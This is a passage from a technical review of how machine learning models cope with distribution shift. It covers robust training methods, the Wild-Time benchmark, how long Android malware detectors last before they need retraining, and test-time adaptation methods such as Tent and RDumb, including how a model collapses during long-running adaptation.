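If the minority's share grows by one point a month, the robust model starts making fewer mistakes than the ordinary one after 14 months. By then it has made many more in total, and the totals don't even out until about 28 months after deployment. An owner who would replace either model before then gets fewer mistakes from ordinary training. The robust model is more attractive if the minority might grow suddenly, or if retraining is so expensive that the break-even penalty calculated earlier is large.

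This assumes that each group stays the same and only the shares change. If a third kind of applicant appears, such as people who earn their living through delivery apps, the 18% and 40% no longer limit the error. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) describes a related problem in how developers choose between models. They often compare models by how they perform on the worst group in a validation set, which assumes that this group will resemble the worst one the model meets later. The paper proposes considering several badly served groups instead.

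A developer can prepare a model for changes over time by using past years as the groups in group DRO. This covers any future data that is a mixture of data from those years, but most new years also contain something that no earlier year did.

### Invariance penalties and data augmentation

Invariance penalties aim to make a model rely on relationships that have held in every past setting. The developer splits the training data into environments, such as years or hospitals, and minimises

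Σ over e of R_e(θ) + λ × Σ over e of penalty_e(θ)

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the usual form of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method from 2019, the penalty comes from multiplying all the model's scores by a number w:

penalty_e = (rate of change of R_e with respect to w, at w = 1)²

If the scores are overconfident in one year, shrinking them slightly would lower that year's loss. The loss therefore has a nonzero rate of change as the scores are scaled, and training adds a penalty. The penalty is zero when slightly stretching or shrinking the scores would not lower the loss in any year. An input that predicts default strongly in some years and weakly in others makes a zero penalty hard to reach, so the model learns to rely on it less.

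This works only if the past environments differ in the ways the future will. If all of a lender's training data come from a housing boom, a link between rising house prices and repayment looks stable. An unstable clue may also still be useful this year, so discarding it can make the model less accurate for now.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as blurred photographs or reworded sentences, and keeps their original answers. It works only if the developer knows which alterations leave the answer unchanged and future data differs from past data in those ways. Training on blurred portraits prepares a model for worse cameras, but not for new hairstyles. A method called mixup blends pairs of examples and also blends their answers. LISA, in the form used below, blends examples that share an answer, so that the model relies less on whatever differs between them.

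By 2020 there were many methods for training a model to withstand shift, and the papers introducing them usually reported an improvement over ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then built DomainBed, a shared test of how well such methods prepare a model for a new source of data, such as sketches after training on photographs. They gave every method the same networks and the same amount of tuning, and ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods on average. Much of the improvement reported earlier probably came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned ordinary training.

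### Wild-Time

The shifts in DomainBed are between sources of data. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about shifts over time. They collected five datasets with dates, covering six tasks, then trained models on the earlier years and tested them on the later ones. Two are the Yearbook portraits and the satellite images described above. The other three are hospital records, used to predict readmission within 15 days and death in hospital; news headlines, to be sorted by topic; and titles of scientific preprints, to be sorted by field.

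They applied group DRO and IRM by treating overlapping time windows as the groups or environments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for hospital deaths, where it gives AUC × 100.

| Task | Ordinary, training years | Ordinary, later years | Group DRO, later years | IRM, later years | LISA, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 52.3 |
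| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 56.9 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 39.1 | 35.8 | 47.8 |

Ordinary models lost between 4 and 18.5 points. The average loss was 11.5 points, about 15% of their original scores, although the abstract gives an average drop of 20%. Yao and colleagues chose datasets partly because performance on them dropped substantially, so the figures do not show how quickly a typical model loses performance. The drops are also decay rather than staleness, so retraining might recover only part of them, as with the Yearbook portraits above.

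No robust method was consistently better than ordinary training. The apparent gains on hospital deaths and Yearbook are hard to trust, because the ordinary model's scores there had standard deviations of about 9 and 6 points across three runs. The clearest differences were on satellite images and preprint titles, where IRM scored 9 and 10 points lower than ordinary training, whose scores on those tasks varied much less between runs.

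Training on one period after another may explain part of the loss on satellite images. Yao and colleagues trained their versions of group DRO and IRM this way, and simple fine-tuning in the same order also scored only 44% on those images. The training order can't explain the loss on preprint titles, where fine-tuning in order scored 50.3%, over 4 points better than ordinary training. Fine-tuning in order gives recent data more influence, which seems to have helped more than looking for patterns common to all years.

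The 2026 studies described above mostly agree. Holzinger and Colletti saw a similar decline on Yearbook, and CORAL did not improve accuracy on satellite images. The best evidence that robust training can help over many years comes from computer security.

### How long a malware detector lasts

An Android malware detector classifies apps as malicious or benign, typically based on the permissions they request and their calls to APIs, the functions that Android provides to apps. Attackers keep changing their code, so detectors quickly become less accurate. According to a 2019 Kaspersky white paper, the detection rate of one commercial classifier fell from almost 100% to below 80% in three months. Researchers have large collections of apps with known dates, which let them track a detector's performance for years after its training.

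For a long time, most studies ignored the dates. They mixed apps from all years and split them at random, so a detector could train on a virus from 2016 and then face its close relative from 2015. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed rules for a fair test, which Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) apply to more data in an extended version of the paper:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
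- The malicious and benign apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising which version of Android an app was written for.
- The share of malware in the test must be realistic, which for Android they put at about 10%. With more malware and fewer benign apps, there are fewer chances for false alarms, and the scores look better.

They summarise a detector's performance by its area under time (AUT), which is close to a plain average over N months:

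AUT(f, N) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

where f(k) is the score, usually F1, in month k.

Kan and colleagues trained Drebin, a linear classifier, on apps from 2014. Its F1 was 0.85 under random splitting. Its AUT under the rules above was 0.50 over the next 48 months, with yearly values of 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, did better in the second year but had almost the same AUT over the four years, 0.49.

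AUT doesn't measure how long a detector stays usable. A detector whose F1 falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 has the same AUT as one that stays at 0.6. If the owner needs an F1 of at least 0.7, the declining detector is good enough for the first third of the period, while the steady one never is.

Tests on newer apps show the same decline over a longer time. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025. The detector that did best on held-out apps from the training years had an F1 of 97 (out of 100) on those apps, 59 on apps from 2016–2017 and 47 on apps from 2018–2025. Its F1 fell because it missed more malware (2% at first, then 51%, then 64%), while its false alarms did not increase.

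In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested detectors based on three kinds of features: an app's declared contents, its behaviour in a test environment, and the structure of its function calls. All three kinds of detector declined steeply. With one common learning method, the F1 of the behaviour-based detector fell from 85 to 25 at the longest gap, below the 36 of the detector based on declared contents, although one might expect an app's behaviour to change less than its code. Combining features raised the longest-gap score to 48, but this is probably optimistic because the researchers chose the best combination for each test after seeing the results.

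### Grouping features by meaning

Malware's code often changes while its purpose stays the same. An early version of the spyware XLoader sent the phone's identity number to its operators through an ordinary web request. Later versions sent similar data through other kinds of connection, which use different APIs. A detector trained to look for the old API misses the new ones.

*Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces APIGraph, which extracts relations between APIs from Android's official documentation, for example that two APIs need the same permission or that one replaces another. It represents each API as a vector, placing APIs with similar relations close together, and groups them into 2,000 clusters. The detector uses these clusters as features instead of individual APIs, so it treats a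 new API that does the same job as an older one as a familiar feature.

They trained four detectors on apps from 2012 and ran them until the end of 2018. Whenever a detector's F1 fell below 0.8, they labelled the apps it classified with the least confidence and retrained it, adding labels until its F1 reached 0.9.

| Detector | Retrainings, original | Retrainings, with APIGraph | Labels, original | Labels, with APIGraph |
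|---|---|---|---|---|
| MamaDroid | 45 | 35 | 22,411 | 14,999 |
| DroidEvolver | 19 | 15 | 20,767 | 12,913 |
| Drebin | 56 | 13 | 167,005 | 6,173 |
| Drebin-DL | 26 | 16 | 28,408 | 9,292 |

This evidence is unusually direct because the measure is the number of retrainings rather than accuracy. The number of labels fell by between 33% and 96%. Drebin needed retraining every five or six months instead of every five or six weeks, and each retraining needed fewer labels. Preparation took two experts only about three days, which they spent on the rules for reading the documentation. But the label count excludes the labels needed to detect that F1 had fallen below 0.8, which the owner would also need in practice.

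Zhang and colleagues also show that retraining recovers much of a detector's lost performance. When they retrained Drebin every year, its AUT over the following year was always at least 0.67, even without APIGraph. The comparison with Kan and colleagues' 0.39 is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that most of the decline in malware detection comes from outdated models rather than harder data.

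APIGraph has helped less on newer data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, added it to DeepDrebin, trained the model on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015. AUT rose from 0.859 to 0.868, compared with a rise from 0.829 to 0.878 when Zhang and colleagues tested a similar network on the same years. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while Zheng and colleagues required only five and so included more borderline cases.

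### Ten years without retraining

Zheng and colleagues' own method, TIF, adapts the idea behind IRM to malware by treating each month of training data as an environment. It first learns to place apps of the same class near one of several centres, because malware consists of many unrelated families. It then adds an invariance penalty across months. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from each later year until mid-2025. They also tested T-stability, which makes a linear detector rely less on features whose usefulness changes over time. The table gives AUT for selected years. The scores are based on macro-F1, which averages the F1 for malicious and benign apps, so they look higher than those of Kan and colleagues.

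| Test year | DeepDrebin | DeepDrebin with TIF | Drebin | Drebin with T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.858 | 0.824 |
| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.794 | 0.724 | 0.718 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| 2025 | 0.616 | 0.654 | 0.595 | 0.636 |

T-stability behaves much like the group-robust model in the two-group example. It is worse than plain Drebin for the first four years and better from the fifth. Its total score over the years doesn't catch up with plain Drebin's until the seventh year, and few owners would go that long without retraining a malware detector.

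TIF scores higher than plain DeepDrebin in every year, but it does not slow the decline. Its score falls by 0.27 over the decade, compared with 0.24 for plain DeepDrebin. TIF lasts longer because it starts higher. An owner who replaced the detector when its yearly score fell below 0.80 would have kept plain DeepDrebin for two years and TIF for three. With a limit of 0.75, plain DeepDrebin would have lasted three years and TIF five. Zheng and colleagues report that in the first year TIF performed almost as well as a detector retrained every month.

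The invariance penalty's contribution is less clear. The rest of the method raised the 2015 score from 0.859 to 0.913, and the penalty added another 0.015. In 2021 the full method scored 0.717 with the penalty and 0.720 without it. But in a version with only the first stage of grouping apps around centres, the penalty raised the 2021 score from 0.704 to 0.731.

TIF also helps less with malware families that were not in the training data. In the last of ten test periods, it gained 0.042 on known families and 0.024 on new ones. New families correspond to the third group, so even this smaller gain is more than group DRO guarantees.

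Zheng and colleagues then combined TIF with a system that updates itself with 100 newly labelled apps whenever its F1 falls below 0.90. With TIF, the system needed 38 updates between 2015 and 2021 instead of 65, which saved about 2,700 labels. As with APIGraph, the trigger requires true labels for each month's apps. Zheng and colleagues call the test idealised for this reason, since a real owner would need some other sign that the detector was failing.

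Two systems from 2026 replace the trained detector with a team of language model agents that examine an app and reason about its purpose. *MARD* (2026) reports stable detection over up to five years, while the accuracy of a rival that updates itself fell to 71% on apps from 2021. *Moirae* (2026) reports good results on apps from several periods without fine-tuning on them. However, a language model released in 2026 was probably trained on security reports about malware from 2021. If so, the tests break the rule that everything used in training must be older than the test apps, and they can't show how well the agents would recognise malware written after the language model was trained.

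## Adapting a model to new inputs without labels

Robust training depends on a guess about which shifts will occur. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the model to new inputs after they arrive. These methods can respond to shifts that show up in the inputs or in the model's predictions, but they cannot correct a pure concept shift because the new inputs have no labels.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

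Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which take each feature the network computes from an image, subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive values on the same scale. Once deployed, the network normally uses the means and standard deviations from its training data. When the light dims or dirt builds up on a lens, these no longer match the features of the new images.

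Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and in dim light these fall to 6 and 1. Normalizing a dim image's value of 7 with the old statistics gives (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, far below average. The new statistics give (7 − 6)/1 = 1, which correctly places it above average for dim images.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, estimate new statistics from a batch of n unlabelled images. A small batch gives noisy estimates, so they blend these with the old ones:

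mean used = (N × training mean + n × batch mean) / (N + n)

The variance follows the same rule. N is the number of images the training statistics count as, so with N = n = 16 the mean in the example would be 8. The network's learned weights stay the same.

They tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs of everyday objects in 1,000 classes, altered by 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and snow at five levels of severity. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, rose from 39.2% to 48.6% when the new statistics came from batches of eight images, and to 50.7% when they came from all the images of a given corruption. Robust training with heavy data augmentation helped more, raising ResNet-50's accuracy to 58.1% on its own and to 64.5% when combined with new statistics.

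The method needs a batch whose images have all shifted in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions within each batch, the method reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. They also found no gain on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by the original procedure, or on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies almost all of the time. Networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained nothing either, and the largest did slightly worse.

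The change in the statistics can also serve as a warning. Schneider and colleagues measured it with a Wasserstein distance and fitted a line relating that distance to accuracy. Within one type of corruption, the line predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 points. When a line fitted on one type was applied to another type in the same general category, its predictions were off by 5 to 15 points. An owner could therefore use the distance to estimate how much accuracy a model loses under a familiar kind of shift, but could hardly do so for an unfamiliar kind.

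### Making predictions more confident

Tent, the method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced, re-estimates the statistics and then also trains a few of the network's weights. Its loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over the batch. For one input with predicted probabilities p_c for the classes c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

A prediction split 60/40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 90/10 has an entropy of 0.33, so lowering the loss makes predictions more confident. For each batch, Tent works as follows:

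1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of every feature from the batch, ignoring the training statistics.
2. Normalise each feature, multiply it by a scale γ and add a shift β, both of which the network learned in training.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The change takes effect with the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's weights. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update all the weights, it never did better than the unadapted model.

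Minimizing the loss should reduce errors because confident predictions are generally more often correct. For a single input, though, the loss can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to whichever class is already most likely. Fitting the same few parameters to a whole batch makes this harder, although a model can still collapse over a long run.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions to small photographs in ten classes. At the highest severity, an unadapted network misclassified 40.8% of the images. New statistics alone reduced the error to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so most of the improvement came from the statistics. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained on deliberately difficult noise. That network still did better than Tent on noise, the type of corruption it was trained to handle.

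Tent can also make a model worse. When a digit classifier trained on handwriting was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. This is likely because a model that is wrong about most inputs mainly becomes more confident in its mistakes. In the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwriting, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

Tent also did not help on ImageNetV2 or on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers built by repeating the procedure used to create CIFAR-10. Models make more errors on both sets than on the originals, even though nobody added noise or blur. Of all these tests, these two are probably the closest to the ordinary changes that lead owners to retrain, so the lack of any gain is discouraging.

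### Practising on a second task

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, use a task whose answers are always available. They turn an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network predict the angle. The network has a shared set of early layers, which then split into one branch for the main task and another for the angle. Before deployment, they train everything together on labelled images, minimising

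loss on the main task + loss on the rotation task

During use, the method makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each new image and adjusts the shared layers in ten steps to lower the rotation loss. The main branch then classifies the image, and the network returns to its original weights. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

A network trained this way misclassified 16.7% of CIFAR-10.1 when it stayed fixed and 15.9% when it adapted. Sun and colleagues describe this as the first improvement of an existing model on that set. The difference is 16 images out of 2,000, so it could easily be partly luck.

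The method works only if getting better at the second task also helps with the first. For a simple class of models, Sun and colleagues proved that adaptation reduces the main loss if the two losses would change the shared weights in sufficiently similar directions. They also measured this similarity in real networks on 75 sets of corrupted images and found that its correlation with the reduction in error was 0.93. But a model's owner cannot check the similarity during use, because computing it requires the true label.

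The benefit of adaptation depends on the task used to adapt the model. On video frames, adapting by predicting image rotation raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but left it at 70.2% on aeroplanes. Many of the aeroplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation angle, and an aeroplane against the sky can look plausible at any angle. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation prediction with filling in hidden parts of the image.

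Tent can adapt a suitable network that is already in service. Test-time training can't, because the network needs the second branch from the start.

### Correcting for new class frequencies

The odds correction for label shift, worked out earlier for loans, extends to any number of classes. If p(y) is the share of class y in the training data and q(y) is its share now, the correction multiplies the predicted probability of each class by q(y)/p(y), then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

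Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half the examples were cases of a disease, but only 10% of patients now have it. The classifier gives a patient a 0.6 probability of having the disease.

- Disease: 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12
- No disease: 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72
- Corrected probability of disease: 0.12/(0.12 + 0.72) ≈ 0.14

A patient who seemed more likely than not to be ill is probably healthy. The corrected classifier gives a probability of illness above 0.5 only if the original gave one above 0.9.

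The harder part is finding the new shares. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, infer them from how often the classifier predicts each class. On held-out labelled data from before the shift, suppose the classifier flags 80% of the people who have the disease and 20% of those who don't. It now flags 26% of all patients. If a share π of them is ill, then

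0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26

so π is 0.10. Simply counting the flags would have put it at 26%. With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each class, and solving them together means inverting the confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class.

The method assumes that each class looks the same as before, that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the classifier flags ill and healthy people at different rates. But if the rates are close, the estimate is very uncertain. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error in the example is about 2 percentage points. For a classifier that flags 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, it is about 16 points, which makes the estimate useless.

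Unlabelled data cannot fully confirm that each class still looks the same. Suppose a new scanner makes the classifier flag 30% of healthy people instead of 20%, while the disease rate stays at 10%. The classifier then flags 35% of all patients, and the calculation puts the share of ill people at 25%. The correction would raise every patient's estimated probability of disease because of a fault in the scanner.

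Lipton and colleagues instead use the ratios q(y)/p(y) to weight the old training examples, then retrain the classifier. This takes computing time but no new labels. Correcting the classifier's output avoids retraining, but works well only if the original probabilities are accurate.

### Data in tables

Nearly all the evidence on test-time adaptation comes from images. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that most methods for changing streams of data target image classification, with text, medical imaging and three-dimensional scans as emerging uses. Some of the methods cannot be applied directly to boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules and are often used by lenders and card companies. Tent, for example, needs normalisation layers and gradients, which these trees lack. The label-shift correction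 works with any classifier whose errors are known, including boosted trees.

The correction suits card fraud better than lending. If fraudulent purchases become more common but look the same as before, the correction is right. But a lender may see more predicted defaults because riskier people have started to apply, which is covariate shift. The original probabilities are then still correct, and the correction would count the extra risk twice. It could raise an applicant's predicted risk from 10% to 20%, as in the earlier loan example, when the true risk was still 10%.

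When the correction is accurate, it can have much the same effect as the yearly recalibration of the loan classifier, without the wait for borrowers to default. Like recalibration, it would not improve the AUC.

### Where adaptation helps and where it harms

Average scores can hide conditions in which adaptation makes performance worse. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) examined separately each of the 75 conditions in CIFAR-10-C, which combine 15 corruptions with five severities and have 10,000 images each. In every condition, they started each method from a fresh copy of the same network, trained on clean images, and fed it images in batches of 200.

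They compared the unadapted network with new statistics alone, with Tent, and with their simplified version of EATA. EATA, a variant of Tent, learns only from confident predictions that differ from earlier ones and penalises movement away from the original weights. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the corruptions.

| Severity | Unadapted | New statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
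| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

Tent raised accuracy by an average of 28 points on noise, 15 on blur, 8 on digital corruptions such as pixelation and compression, and 5 on weather. The other two methods trailed Tent by about 2 points on noise and by 1 point or less elsewhere. Tent raised the network's accuracy from 27% to 67% in the hardest condition, the most severe form of a noise that replaces scattered pixels.

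Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions: the three mildest changes in brightness and the mildest fog, contrast and defocus blur. The other two methods also lowered it in the second-mildest fog. In all these conditions, the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small. For the mildest change in brightness, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with Tent, 0.9 with EATA and 0.8 with new statistics alone.

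Small losses in accuracy still matter if mild conditions are much more common than severe ones, as they are for most cameras. Suppose Tent lowers accuracy by 1 point on ordinary images and raises it by 28 points on noisy ones. It then reduces total mistakes only if more than about 3.5% of the images are noisy. An owner who could tell when the noise had started, and adapt only then, would avoid the loss.

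EATA's extra training had almost no effect, changing accuracy by an average of 0.09 points compared with new statistics alone. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that EATA's filter for reliable predictions left too little to learn from. The filter for repeated predictions is a more likely cause. It discards an image when the predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier ones. Once that average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32, and a less confident one has more. The filter would then discard every image, so the result is weak evidence of how EATA would perform with a more suitable threshold.

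They are also cautious about ranking the methods, because the confidence intervals for the average gains overlap. But those intervals are wide mainly because the conditions differ so much, and every method faced the same conditions. Tent had the highest average gain at every severity and in every category, which is fairly good evidence that it was the best of the three on this benchmark.

### Two methods cited for reducing retraining

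Regol and colleagues cite two works as examples of how robustness or adaptation can reduce the need for retraining. Neither measured a retraining interval.

Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*, leave the model as it is and change how they obtain a prediction from it. A shifted image may land in a small pocket where the model gives the wrong class, surrounded by a much larger region where it gives the right one. Their method tests how stable each possible answer is:

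1. Find the distance from the image to the nearest altered version that the model confidently assigns to another class.
2. Within that distance, find for each class the altered version that the model assigns to it most confidently.
3. Around each of these, within half the distance, find the point where confidence in that class is lowest.
4. Choose the class for which this lowest confidence is highest.

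They tried it on corrupted images, drawings and other renditions of objects, rotated and shifted images, and images altered by an attacker to cause mistakes. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, the best version usually gained between 0.5 and 2 points of accuracy. Gains were much larger on images rotated by up to 20 degrees, where one model's accuracy rose from 44% to 61% and another's from 75% to 88%.

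The method helped models already trained with strong augmentation or against attacks, but made little difference to models trained in the ordinary way. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that a model needs some robustness to begin with, since the distance in the first step was orders of magnitude smaller for ordinary models. The method can therefore add to robust training but can't replace it. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was still below 5%.

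Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner for self-driving cars that imitates an expert driver. It uses several models trained on the same kind of demonstrations, each of which scores a possible path by how likely the expert would be to take it. The scores agree in familiar scenes, so a large variance suggests that the scene is new. One version of the planner chooses the path whose lowest score is highest, which applies the worst-case principle of robust training to models instead of distributions. Another chooses the path with the highest average score.

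They trained it in one simulated town and tested it on kinds of road the town lacked. The table gives the percentage of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation.

| Road | Single model | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74 | 87 | 84 |
| Hills | 70 | 88 | 98 |
| Roundabouts | 20 | 42 | 38 |

The planner still failed on most roundabouts. For such cases, Filos and colleagues propose a version that asks the expert to take over when the variance passes a threshold, records what the expert does and updates the models. In their tests, the simulator's autopilot served as the expert, and success rates rose as it gave more demonstrations. They warn that this version needs many demonstrations and is prone to forgetting what it learned earlier.

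An expert's demonstration is a label, so the second version is closer to frequent, small retrainings than to adaptation without labels. It can still reduce labelling effort by collecting demonstrations only where the models disagree.

### What adaptation costs to run

| Method | What changes | Extra computation per input | Inputs needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics | Means and variances | Almost none | A batch with the same shift, ideally 16 or more |
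| Tent | Means, variances, scales and shifts | One gradient calculation | A batch |
| Test-time training | The shared layers | Ten gradient steps, or one online | One |
| Label-shift correction | One ratio per class | Almost none | Many recent predictions |
| Decision region quantification | Nothing in the model | Hundreds of gradient calculations | One |

The last row assumes ten classes and about 20 steps for each search, which is where accuracy levelled off in Schwinn and colleagues' tests.

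A gradient calculation usually takes about twice as much computing as a prediction, so Tent roughly triples the computing for each input. Unlike the fixed cost of retraining, this added cost grows with the number of predictions. It hardly matters for a company that makes 10,000 predictions a month. For a company that makes a billion a month at a thousandth of a cent each, Tent raises the monthly bill from 10,000 to 30,000 dollars. After ten months, that company has spent an extra 200,000 dollars, eight times the cost of the 25,000-dollar retraining in the earlier example.

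Dependence on batches causes other difficulties. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests on six corruptions, new statistics gave 82.3% accuracy with batches of 32 and 83.6% with batches of 512. Tent peaked at 85.1% with batches of 128 and fell slightly at 512, perhaps because larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of images. Waiting to fill a batch also delays the answers. And the result for one input depends on the others in its batch, so the same X-ray could get a different diagnosis if different patients came in that day.

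The adapting model is also no longer the one its owner validated. Wang and colleagues note that Tent produces a new model with every update. At 200 inputs per batch, 10,000 predictions a month would produce 50 models, and no organisation is likely to put each of them through a full approval. Maharana and colleagues point out that an adapting model can lose the ability to generalise that its owner checked before deployment.

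Tent changes so few numbers that the owner could save them after each update. An auditor could then reconstruct any past version, but only after it had been in use. The owner can also run a fixed set of labelled cases through each new version before it serves anyone. Old cases can reveal whether an update has damaged the model on familiar inputs, but finding out whether it helped with the new inputs requires labels for those inputs.

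## What happens when adaptation runs for a long time

Early tests of test-time adaptation started each method from a fresh copy of the model for every type of shift. But putting off retraining for months requires a single model that keeps adapting to whatever data arrives. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches. Longer tests run to more than 100,000 batches, though, and by then many methods are less accurate than a model that never adapts.

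### How a model collapses

Collapse, in which a model predicts only a few classes whatever the input, can start with an ordinary mistake. Suppose a wildlife camera uses Tent, and fog rolls in:

1. The fog blurs a deer, and the model gives a 55% probability of goat and 45% of deer. The pseudo-label is "goat", which is wrong.
2. The update makes the model surer, so the same picture would now get 57% for goat. Because the update changes scales and shifts that apply to every image, the scores of other animals also move slightly towards goat.
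3. Another foggy deer, which would have come out as 51% deer, comes out as 51% goat. This second wrong label pushes the model in the same direction as the first.
4. The more often the model predicts goat, the more updates favour goat, until the model mislabels deer in clear weather too.
5. The model predicts goat with near certainty for almost every animal.

A collapsed model's average entropy is close to zero, the lowest possible value. Because Tent updates the model only to minimise entropy, further updates do nothing to correct the collapse.

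The last stages can be sudden. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked how often an adapting model predicted each of ten of its classes on a stream where all classes were equally common. The predictions were varied at first, then abruptly became less varied, and eventually the model stopped predicting any of the ten.

A model can also drift without favouring any class, because every batch gives a slightly different update. Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *ReservoirTTA*, show that the variance of the weights θ grows in proportion to the number of updates t:

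Var(θ after t updates) ≈ t × η² × V

where η is the step size and V is the average variance of the gradients. The typical distance grows with the square root of t, so 100 times as many updates carry the weights about 10 times as far. Vray and colleagues assume that adaptation fails beyond a certain distance from the best weights, which makes failure more likely the longer it runs. They also assume that the updates lead to the best weights on average. Errors that all point the same way, as with the goats, break this assumption and could cause collapse much sooner.

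### A stream of 7.5 million images

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test adaptation over long periods. It uses the corruptions from ImageNet-C but applies two to each image. One fades as the other grows, in steps of a quarter of a severity level, and then a third corruption replaces the first. Press and colleagues chose the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy would stay at about 34% on the Easy version, 17% on Medium and 2% on Hard. A change in a method's accuracy over time therefore reflects the method rather than harder images. Each version has nine runs, which differ in the order of the corruptions and how fast they change.

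Each run contains 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. How long that would take in practice depends on how heavily the owner uses the model. A camera that classifies one image per second would take about three months to process that many images. A company that makes 10,000 predictions a month would take over 60 years, and one that makes a billion a month would take less than six hours.

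These were the average accuracies, in per cent. ETA is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the original weights.

| Method (ResNet-50) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 updates | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

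Tent does better than recalculating normalization statistics alone in short tests, but far worse when adaptation runs for a long time. Recalculating the statistics is safe for any length of time because the network computes them afresh for each batch, so errors can't build up.

The last row shows the method that Press and colleagues named RDumb, which returns the model to its original weights at fixed intervals. It beat all the methods that were more elaborate. It works because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declining more slowly than it rose. A reset therefore lowers accuracy only briefly and removes all the accumulated errors. The exact interval matters little. In a test on other corruptions, accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 updates, 46.0% with resets every 500 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

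Fixed resets also help with validation, since the model regularly returns to the version its owner approved. But the model has to relearn the same short-term adjustments after every reset, so it never improves over the months. If the data shift too far for a few hundred updates to correct, only retraining will help.

### Anchoring to the original weights

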